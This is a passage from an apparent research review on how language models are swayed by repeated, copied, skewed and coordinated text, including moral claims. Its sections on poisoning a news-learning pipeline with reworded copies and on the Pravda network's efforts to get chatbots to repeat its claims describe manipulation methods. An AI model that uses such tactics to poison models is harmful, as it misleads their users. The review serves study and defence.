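Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but too strongly. If it had counted sources correctly, its acceptance rate would have returned to roughly the 64% seen after a single report. Instead, it rejected all the false claims and all the true ones about invented people. When "unsure" was available, it gave that answer every time it saw the note, which is much more sensible. It also became less trusting when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, but it didn't become more trusting when a note falsely described identical reports as independent. It seems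 to have treated information about sources mainly as a warning.

Wording also had an effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, although the experimenters had written all three. An operator who rewords each copy could therefore persuade the model more easily than one who reposts the same text.

### Repeated words and agreeing sources

Metales and colleagues usually attributed each copy to a different outlet, so a judge might have been responding to the number of outlets or to the number of times it read the claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated these two effects. They gave 13 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) pairs of small tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. When each table appeared once, the models generally favoured information from a government office over a newspaper, and both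 over individuals.

Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side against the government side in three ways. When two users each posted the same table, the models' preference moved towards them by an average of 34 percentage points. When one user's table appeared twice, it moved by 30 points, enough to make every model favour the repeated information. When the table appeared once with both users named above it, the preference moved by only 6 points. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of users it came from.

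Telling the models to consider who supported each answer and to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Schuster and colleagues then retrained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer as it originally had without repetition, even when one of the tables appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the retraining reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 in conflicts between government and social media sources, which had not appeared in training.

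The repair is impressive for such a small model, but it might go too far. The retrained model distinguished less between two users who posted separately and two users named above one table. If it now gives both cases little weight, it may be ignoring a second independent source as well as copies. Schuster and colleagues also don't know whether the method works outside their artificial tables.

How software divides a text can matter as much as repetition. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words of evidence either as one record or as four. When the words came from a single document, splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 points. When they came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Search systems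 commonly split long pages before a model reads them, so an essay on filial duty might gain influence merely because of its length.

Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by source before the model reads them, so that each source makes one limited contribution while keeping any details that only some of its records contain. Someone has to supply the groups, and the researchers prove that software can't always work them out from the text, because sometimes the same words could have come from either one source or four. The right grouping also depends on the claim, since two articles may share a source for one figure and not for another.

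*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used real web pages about 1,635 controversial questions. For a random 200 of these questions, models received documents that all opposed their initial answer. The documents were either different pages or paraphrases of a single page. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer 67.6% of the time after reading different pages and 76.5% of the time after reading paraphrases. The other three models also changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points.

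Different pages influenced the models more than paraphrases when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases had more influence as the number grew. Some of the paraphrases' advantage may come from their prose, because GPT-4o wrote them and many of the original pages were weak or barely relevant. Starting with one document on each side made the models harder to persuade and reduced the effect of paraphrases. Different pages then had more influence on Llama-3.1-70B, though paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models.

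Removing pages and measuring how a model's answer changes is more reliable than asking the model which page influenced it. Naphade found the page whose removal most changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer to each question, and the model named that page only 26% of the time.

Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ross and colleagues (2026) in which duplicates and paraphrases did little to help models answer questions about fictional material correctly, while varied documents helped a lot. This is compatible with Naphade's result, because repetition can change a model's answer without making it correct. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) studied groups of language models that share a memory and found that the model making the final decision gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many members. The label was enough to produce this effect, whereas the models in Schuster and colleagues' test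 mostly ignored a second name.

Mere exposure to a claim can also make it seem truer, even when nobody presents it as evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, students rated how true statements seemed in three sessions two weeks apart, and gave repeated statements higher ratings, whether they were true or false. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar effect in an early OpenAI model.

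Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested the effect of repetition on four newer models. Each model commented on five simulated social media feeds, all containing the same statement, and then rated that statement alongside three new ones. Repetition raised Gemma-3-4B's truth ratings in particular, while Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements as more interesting and important as well as truer. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly truer but lower in other respects. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. Because the results varied so much across four models, it would be rash to assume that every model has the same weakness.

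### One report per cluster

If a model can't discount copies, software can remove them before the model reads the text. Metales and colleagues tested this in a system that learns from the news. A judge read reports of each claim and decided whether to accept it, and a small model, the student, then trained on the accepted claims. The judge saw either every report so far, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each cluster of copies the software detected.

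In a simulated month of news, each lie had one original report and ten word-for-word copies. When the judges were shown only one report per cluster, the share of these lies they accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted fell by up to 4.2 points. The benefit was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which needed only one report to accept a claim.

Metales and colleagues then inserted the claims into real news articles and ran the detectors on them, using both shared wording and the test for new names and figures. The table gives the share of claims their two judges accepted.

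| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per cluster | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprinted articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewritten articles | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

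The result for reprints looks better than it should, because the experimenters had used the same detector to find those clusters in the first place. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, and they show a large improvement. Removing copies also made the judges accept fewer true claims. The drop was about 2 points for phi4 but about 10 for Llama 3.2, because repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims too.

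The method did nothing against two sources that agreed on a lie and wrote separate reports, because there was no copied text to remove. It would also do nothing about agreement among honest writers who share a moral tradition.

Counting reports without a judge did worse. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the truths, many of which had fewer than three reports. With real articles, a rule that required two separate clusters accepted 99% of the coordinated lies and half the truths. Requiring two sources does little to stop an attacker, who can easily arrange them, and it rejects true claims that have only one honest witness.

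Once a claim reached the student, further copies made little difference. The student learned 86% of the copied lies about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83% when it accepted each claim only once. But the system also retrained the student on earlier claims, so a claim accepted once could be trained on more than once. The copies had their main effect earlier, by making the judge more likely to accept the claim.

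### How people count sources

Models may not be much worse than people at distinguishing repeated sources from independent ones. *Social influence and informational independence* (Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, 2020) discusses an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) in which participants read newspaper articles about Japan's economy. For some participants, every optimistic article quoted the same economist, and for others each quoted a different one. This difference had no detectable effect on their responses, a finding now known as the illusion of consensus.

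In the other experiment, Mercier and Miton (2019) told participants what three friends thought of a restaurant. The participants gave the friends' opinions less weight if all three added that Peter had told them it was disappointing. This suggests that people can discount a shared source when it is obvious. But as Sulik and colleagues point out, friends who cite Peter may never have eaten there, so participants might have discounted their opinions because they were hearsay rather than because they shared a source.

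Sulik and colleagues designed a test without this problem. They showed 200 people a cartoon town in which five residents watched the news and then predicted an election. Participants could see which channel each resident watched. In one version four of the five watched the same channel, and in another the five were spread over four channels. Participants moved towards the residents' prediction by almost exactly the same amount in both versions, whether or not they believed the residents had chosen their channels.

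An ideal participant would have moved further when the five people used four reports than when they used two, though not enormously so. With the error rates from the storm example, someone who starts at 50% should reach 97% with four reports, but 89% if four people relied on one report and the fifth on another. A version in which the residents merely repeated the newsreader's prediction would have been a harsher test.

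The three experiments suggest that people don't reliably check whether claims share a source, but may take a shared source into account when someone points it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved somewhat similarly, whereas a note saying there was only one source had no effect on phi4 or Llama 3.2.

### The missing test with moral claims

Almost all of these experiments concern facts. Sulik and colleagues' study also included residents' opinions on moral questions such as decriminalising cannabis, but only to distract participants from the purpose of the experiment. Participants changed their moral opinions about half as much as their predictions, though the residents sometimes already agreed with them on the moral questions. Naphade's 95 topics include ethics and bioethics, but the published averages combine them with subjects such as volcanology and plastic surgery.

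A brief search found no experiment that varied how many copies of a moral claim a language model read, or how many independent people had made it. Two findings that Bouleimen and colleagues cite make such an experiment seem worthwhile. Geng and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to change their moral or political positions after discussions with other models or after reading opposing views. Udry and Barber (2024) report in a review that repetition makes people judge an act less unethical. If models responded the same way, reading many accounts of a wrong act could make them judge it less harshly, even if every writer condemned it.

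The effect may be smaller for familiar moral questions, because models' training data already covers them extensively and Metales and colleagues found that prior knowledge offers some protection. When claims contradicted facts that phi4 had learned, three copies raised its acceptance of the false claims only from 7% to 24%. A moral essay also contains an argument, which a model might assess regardless of how often it appears. But for an unfamiliar question, such as what someone owes a distant relative under a little-known custom, the model may have little to draw on except the pages it is given.

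The size and age of the models also limit these findings. Many of the tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the strongest judge in Metales and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. Newer models may be better at recognising copies but may still be swayed by them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a report with impossible statistics. The models could often identify the flaw when they reviewed the report alone, but when they had to combine it with three other sources, the impossible statistics were about 74% as persuasive as valid ones. Telling the models to check the statistics lowered their trust in the valid ones too, much as the note about a shared source made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims.

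A test of whether models discount copied moral claims would need three conditions: one essay about a question, ten reprints of it, and ten essays by people who reached the same conclusion separately. If a model discounts copies, its answers after reading the reprints should stay close to its answers after reading the single essay. Testing for the same effect in training would require training one model on the reprints and another on the separate essays. In both tests, the authors of the separate essays would need different upbringings, since their agreement could otherwise come from a shared tradition.

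## Over-represented communities, languages and periods

Even if developers could remove every copy from a corpus and keep only passages by people who had thought about a question for themselves, a count of those passages could still badly misrepresent what people believe, because people who write web pages differ from people who don't. This selection skew builds up in stages. A passage enters the corpus only if its author is online and writes about moral questions in public, a crawler finds the page, and filters keep it. Developers then decide how many times to train a model on it.

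### From people to passages

About three-quarters of the world's people used the internet in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union. The share was above 90% in high-income countries and around a quarter in low-income ones. A retired teacher in Norway is therefore much more likely to write online about what children owe their parents than a farmer in Niger who depends on her children.

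Most people who are online rarely publish a moral judgment. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses six months of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was in the wrong. The posts drew 684,360 direct replies. An earlier version of the paper put the forum's subscribers at over 22 million, so at most about 3% of them replied. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues) describes Reddit's users as a biased sample of mainly young men in North America.

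The crawler adds its own skew. Common Crawl's archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages, only part of the web. In its crawls from early 2026, 29.70% of pages had European addresses (such as those ending in .de), 8.89% had Asian ones and 0.61% had African ones, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. Each region's true share is higher, because 45% of pages had .com or .net addresses, which people anywhere can use.

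These shares depend heavily on which addresses the crawler visits. Europe's share fell from 22.76% in 2012 to 5.97% in 2013, then rose from 4.69% in 2015 to 25.83% in 2018. The European web can't have shrunk by three-quarters in a year, so these swings must mostly come from changes in what was crawled.

English was the main language of about 43% of pages in Common Crawl's January 2025 crawl, followed by Russian with 6% and German with 5.6%. Common Crawl calculates these shares with software that can identify 160 languages, and counts only each page's main language. Thousands of smaller languages therefore never appear in the statistics.

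Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of the official figures for August 2026, lists 122 language codes that each cover less than 0.1% of pages. Its total of 1.7 billion native speakers is a rough estimate, because speaker numbers could be traced for only seven of the codes. Gujarati, one of the seven, has about 65 million native speakers, or 0.8% of the world's population, but only 0.0127% of the pages, about one-sixtieth of its share of the population.

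The crawl may also exaggerate how much of the web is in English. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at 20% of all web pages and Chinese at 19%, though these figures rely partly on estimates. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites instead of pages, and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026. Sites that publish in several languages may explain part of the difference. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, much of English's lead in the crawl comes from the crawler rather than the web. Common Crawl accepts that English is over-represented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to help correct this.

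Developers can widen the gap in representation again when they choose how much of each kind of text to include in the training mix. Meta reported in 2024 that only about 8% of the training text for its Llama 3 models was multilingual, less than half the share of computer code. Repeating the pages that score highest on quality filters then multiplies any advantage the filters gave the people who wrote them.

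Moderate differences at each stage can produce a very large difference at the end. The rates below are invented and compare two communities with equal numbers of adults, in which each writer produces one page.

| Stage | First community | Second community | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who are online | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Of those, people who write publicly about moral questions | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |
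| Pages that the crawler finds | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Pages that the filters keep | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Average number of times a model reads each page | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

For every 100,000 adults, the model is trained on pages from the first community 3,240 times and on pages from the second 81 times. This is a ratio of 40 to one, although no single stage favours the first community by more than three to one.

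### What the filters remove

Researchers have studied the filters more closely than most other stages. The builders of C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The list also removed many inoffensive pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

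Quality filters can favour a social class without anyone intending it. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) imitated the filter behind GPT-3 and ran it on the student newspapers of American high schools. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages that Reddit users link to tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the filter's scores did not track other measures of quality, such as a news source's factual accuracy. There is no reason to think the scores track moral judgment any better.

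Lucy and colleagues (2024) studied how filtering affects authors, using 10.3 million self-descriptions from personal and company websites. They found that some quality filters select mainly by subject, and that language classifiers can fail to recognise English from some parts of the world. An essay by a Nigerian writer could therefore be removed before any quality filter scored it.

Some pipelines score pages by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on reference text predicts the page. Even a well-written page in a minority dialect will get a bad score, because the reference text contains little of that dialect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* adds that for some languages the scoring model was trained on only a small corpus. Where that corpus is mostly scripture, ordinary conversation may look like an error.

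Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on sentences that mention gender or regional origin in 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, a sexual word list of the kind used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those about Central Americans, while two filters based on trained classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%.

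Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters flag marginalised groups too often. Their percentages don't quite establish this, because every sentence in the comparison had already set off at least one filter. The figures show which filters flagged a sentence, but not how often sentences about transgender people are flagged overall. Among the sentences compared, a list of slurs flagged those about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%). Also, anyone can write a sentence that mentions a group, not only its members. Pornography sites that label people by nationality might explain the unusually high rate for Central Americans.

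Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so this isn't the filters' general error rate, but it does show that the filters can delete a good deal of harmless text. On moral questions, the deleted text may include writing by the people who know most about a practice. For example, a corpus filtered by sexual vocabulary could contain many essays about whether gay couples should raise children but few by gay parents.

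### When the text was written

Web corpora also over-represent recent writing. Dodge and colleagues took a million addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved each page. They estimated that 92% of the pages dated from the decade before C4's 2019 crawl. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later.

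The period a corpus covers can reverse which moral view appears to be the majority. In Gallup's polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A corpus that sampled both years equally would show a nearly even split, which existed in neither year.

Web pages often express views that are older than the pages themselves. A website from 2015 may reproduce Leviticus or a letter by Seneca, so sorting a corpus by page date hides some of the old moral teaching it contains.

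Digitised books add older writing on a larger scale. In 2025, Harvard's library released nearly a million public-domain volumes for training AI, mostly from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, containing about 242 billion tokens. But in the United States, anyone may copy books published before 1931, while many later ones need permission. Developers who combine free books with web text will therefore have plenty of writing from before 1931 and from the past two decades. They will have much less from the years when people were arguing about racial segregation and the end of European empires, unless they license or scan newer books.

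Adding old books doesn't produce a fair sample of past opinion either, because few people in 1800 could get a book published.

Whether favouring recent text is a defect depends on why opinion has changed. If people have learned from earlier mistakes, recent text is better moral evidence than old text. Attitudes to interracial marriage seem a clear case. But the newest educated opinion has also been badly wrong. In the 1920s, many American reformers considered it enlightened to sterilise people they called unfit, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. A model trained on the latest text that year might well have treated opposition to the law as old-fashioned, especially as much of that opposition came from Catholics.

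In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggested judging a change of opinion by how it came about. In her view, a change is better evidence of progress if it came from processes that correct the biases of powerful people, such as protest by the people a practice harms. This seems a sensible test, but applying it requires knowing how opinion changed, which the dates of passages don't show.

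The number of people who write in favour of a new view doesn't show whether it is an improvement, because a generation may change its mind for one shared reason. Someone who wants only to count the views of people alive today has a simpler reason to prefer recent text, since old text records other people's views.

### Why size does not cure skew

Biases do not necessarily average out, even in a corpus of billions of pages. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) showed why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, using an identity that holds for any sample.

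Take a yes-or-no moral question, and score each person in a population 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let f be the share of people the corpus includes, and suppose for now that it counts each of them once. The error is the share of included people who say "yes" minus the share in the whole population. It equals the covariance between being included and saying "yes", divided by f. A covariance is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of each. Inclusion is also a yes-or-no matter, with a spread of √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f), so:

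error = correlation between inclusion and opinion × √((1 − f)/f) × spread of opinion

Suppose the corpus includes one billion of the world's five billion or so adults, so f is 0.2 and the square root is 2. If opinion is evenly divided, its spread is 0.5. A correlation of 0.05 then gives an error of 0.05 × 2 × 0.5, or five percentage points, so the corpus shows 55% for "yes" when the true figure is 50%. A small difference in inclusion is enough to produce this error, with 22% of people who would say "yes" in the corpus and 18% of those who would say "no".

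A random sample of n people typically misses the true figure by the spread divided by √n. Setting this equal to Meng's error and solving for n gives the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate:

n = (f/(1 − f))/correlation²

The estimate from the billion adults is off by five percentage points, which makes it about as accurate as an estimate from a random sample of 0.25/0.0025, or 100, people. Anyone who treated the billion as a random sample would claim a margin of error of about 0.003 percentage points.

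| Share of people included | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 400 | 100 |

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley and colleagues, 2021) compares survey estimates with official records. One survey of American Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021, its estimate of the share of adults who had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks overestimated the share by 14 points. An Axios-Ipsos poll collected only about 1,000 responses a week but recruited respondents more carefully, and its estimates were reliable.

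These results fit Meng's identity. The Facebook survey reached roughly 0.1% of the United States' approximately 255 million adults each week, so the square-root term in the identity is about 32. With a spread of about 0.49, an error of 17 points requires a correlation of only 0.011. The equivalent random sample is about eight people, close to the ten that Bradley and colleagues report. The survey's organisers had already weighted the responses by age and gender, so this correlation remained after that correction.

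Nobody can calculate how strongly people's moral opinions correlate with whether they are in a web corpus, because there are no official records of those opinions to compare the corpus with. The correlation also differs between questions. It may be weak for opinions on jumping a queue. Views on obeying one's parents are more likely to be skewed in the corpus, since age, schooling and religion affect both what people think and whether they write online.

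More crawling helps only if it changes the mix of people included. If it raises the included shares from 22% and 18% to 33% and 27%, the corpus covers 50% more people, but 55% of them still say "yes". A real corpus counts passages rather than people, which can make the error much larger. If each included person who says "yes" wrote two passages and each who says "no" wrote one, the original 22% and 18% would produce 44 "yes" passages for every 18 "no" passages, and support for "yes" would appear to be 71%.

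### Moral answers in six languages

Models trained on a corpus dominated by English might give different moral answers in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. It used two sets of questions originally in English, one originally in Chinese, and translations of all three. A fourth set, UniMoral, contains 194 dilemmas per language, with the dilemmas and judgments collected separately for each language.

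The models' verdicts sometimes changed with the language of the question. For questions translated from English, the verdict differed from the one on the English version in 18% of cases for Spanish, 20% for Russian and 21% for Chinese. Some of these changes may come from faulty translation, though the study's checks suggest the translations mostly kept the original meaning.

UniMoral uses no translation. The table shows how well the models matched the majority judgment in each language, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

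| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

On the questions that came from Chinese, the models scored highest in Russian (0.51), and slightly higher in English than in Chinese itself.

The models may score higher in English because they work better in that language, rather than because they know English speakers' morals best. A model that always gives the same answer to two-way choices scores 0.33 on this measure when the right answers are evenly split. A score of 0.32 in Hindi therefore suggests trouble with the task itself, perhaps including the required answer format. Each language also has its own UniMoral dilemmas, and some sets may be harder than others.

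The study then used another model to label the ethical theories in Qwen-3.5-27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their effect on well-being, had the largest share in every language except Hindi, at 38% to 56%. In Hindi, reasoning from duties came first with 38%. Appeals to divine command never exceeded 3%, which is surprisingly low for Arabic. These shares partly reflect the test, because most of the questions came from English and some prompts told the model to apply a particular theory, such as utilitarianism.

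A further analysis tested whether the values of the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas predicted the models' choices. Concern for care did not significantly predict the choices in any language, and none of the measured values did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With only 194 dilemmas in each language, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link.

The researchers also searched OLMo 2's training text for wording from its answers in all six languages. About 97% of the web pages matched to English answers were in English, 89% of those matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those matched to Spanish answers were in Spanish. One web-crawl dataset supplied 72–78% of the matches for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about half for Chinese, and only 18% for Russian. The ten most frequent matches for Arabic and Hindi answers were mostly English pages.

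*One Model, Many Morals* infers that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different and often local training text. The tracing can't show this, because a Hindi answer will mostly share wording with Hindi pages even if the model learned the moral idea from English ones. Such borrowing between languages is quite likely, because Kazdan and colleagues found that a text and its translation have similar effects on training in capable models.

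### Fewer values than the forum

Skew can also reduce the variety of moral reasons a model gives. Russo and colleagues tested this with 1,618 of the Reddit dilemmas. To make it harder for models to recall the originals, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that it never identified as coming from the forum. They asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared how often models and people judged the behaviour acceptable.

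The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best single models, all from OpenAI, and 22 points when several different models supplied the answers. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models where people were almost evenly divided. A model that gave one verdict 84% of the time in those cases would have a gap of about that size. Telling the models to answer as forum members of particular ages and genders did not improve on the best results.

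The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values than those of Reddit users, who are themselves a narrow group. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of value mentions in the models' reasons, while the users' top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the users'. Other concerns, such as inclusivity and communication, made up a much larger share of the users' mentions.

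The frequency of views in the training text probably doesn't explain this narrowing. A model that had only learned to predict Reddit comments should reproduce their variety, just as the model in the invented example about elderly parents learned to answer "no" 70% of the time. Russo and colleagues also found that prompting each model with a set of values sampled from the reasons people offered on similar topics improved the match with people by 64.3% and raised the diversity of values by 13.1%. The models may have learned the rarer values but seldom used them unless prompted, or they may just have been following the prompt, which supplied the values.

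### Separating the corpus from later tuning

Post-training is one possible cause of the narrowing, and it can also change which groups a model resembles. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models without post-training came closest to people with lower incomes, moderate politics and Protestant or Catholic beliefs. Models tuned with human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, wealthier and more educated people. A chatbot's liberal answers are therefore weak evidence that liberal views dominate its training corpus.

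Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reports a similar early result from comparing PaLM, a Google model from 2022, with different countries' answers to the World Values Survey. On whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. PaLM had apparently had little or no tuning for conversation. One question can't establish a model's values, though, and wording matters a great deal. Johnson also found that LaMDA, another Google model, gave divergent answers to slightly different versions of a question about the importance of family.

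The tracing of OLMo 2 gives a little evidence about the two stages. For English answers, 96.4% of the matched documents came from pretraining, 2.8% from post-training, and the rest from a stage in between. Post-training can still be important, because its data is such a tiny fraction of the whole that 2.8% is far more than its size would predict. *One Model, Many Morals* suggests that post-training text may match more often because it contains explanations written in a chatbot's style, wherever the moral ideas came from.

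The tests share some of the corpus's skew. Clausen and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets for assessing models' moral judgment and found that the great majority trace back to three, all built mainly from Reddit posts and the work of paid online annotators. One of the three supplied most of the English questions in *One Model, Many Morals*, and the Chinese questions belong to the same family. A model whose answers match the views of Reddit users will tend to do well on such tests, whether or not most people hold those views.

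## Coordinated and machine-written text

Selection skew distorts a count even when every passage expresses its author's sincere view, and some passages don't. One organiser can publish under hundreds of names, and users can have a language model turn other people's writing into as many new pages as they want. In both cases, the pages may greatly outnumber the people who thought about the question.

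### One organiser, many apparent authors

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million comments for repeal, and one college student had sent 7.7 million against repeal under invented names. A tally of the comments would mostly have reflected how many fake ones each side submitted.

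The best-documented case on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of sites that spread pro-Kremlin material. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, describes about 150 sites that target 49 countries and published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites look independent of one another, but they only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French agency Viginum traced the sites to one company in Crimea.

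Few people seem to read these sites. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that Katharina Bews, a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed the German site and found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. So the 3.6 million articles provide almost no evidence of how many people hold a view, and they add no sources beyond the outlets they copy.

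If an organiser would push a claim whether or not it was true, the whole campaign does not change the odds that the claim is true. A campaign can even be evidence against the claim. For example, an organiser might campaign for 10% of the true claims that would suit it and 40% of the false ones, because the true ones spread without help. Discovering a campaign would then divide the odds that its claim is true by four.

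Organised agreement can be sincere. If a charity drafts a letter and 10,000 members post it, the argument has one source, but 10,000 people may hold the view. The text alone doesn't show whether the posts came from 10,000 members or from one operator with 10,000 accounts.

Other writers can also make a coordinated page look independent by citing it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link doesn't show that the Wikipedia editor agreed with the linked article, but if the editor relied on it, a corpus that includes both pages appears to have two sources for one claim.

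Some governments openly publish enough to make up a significant share of web text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media in the FineWeb corpora and puts its share as high as 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur. Governments can also create agreement by silencing people. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda sites from its training text and also filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics. It argues that agreement on those topics reflects laws against contradicting the state rather than a consensus in society. The people who wrote these pages may be sincere and may never have met, but anyone who knew the law could have predicted what they would publish.

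### Manipulation or missing coverage

NewsGuard also tested whether the Pravda network's claims reached chatbots. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, wording each question in three ways. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles. One of the three wordings was designed to elicit misinformation, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer false answers.

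An academic audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition. In April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two cities. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The network's sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those cited them to support the claim. The citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers therefore attributed them to data voids, topics with little reliable information available, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

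That explanation fits their results, but the evidence is limited because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions and nearly all the citations came from one chatbot, Copilot. The two explanations are also compatible, since an organiser may publish on a neglected topic because nobody else has. The researchers acknowledge that some data voids may be artificial.

A later test by the Global Disinformation Index, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), supports the view that missing coverage matters. The organization chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets ignored. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. These figures include answers that named the source or questioned the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and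 Mistral in 48%. The academic audit's much lower rate may be partly due to its older models and stricter definition of support.

These tests concern facts rather than moral judgments. Because the chatbots tested search the web, the results don't show whether the network's articles entered any model's training text or changed what it learned. They suggest, however, that a coordinated moral claim would have most influence where few other pages discuss the subject. Ten pages could be the majority of those on what a little-known custom requires of a widow, while thousands might barely change the overall balance of pages on whether lying is wrong.

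Blocking known sites is only a partial remedy. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites almost disappeared from the results, but about as many answers agreed with the claims as before (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The test was too small to rule out a difference. *SWARM* (2026) reports on trained coders who checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported a narrative, because mainstream sites carried the narratives too. Some smaller language models made the opposite mistake by treating pages about a narrative as endorsements of it.

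### How much of the web models have written

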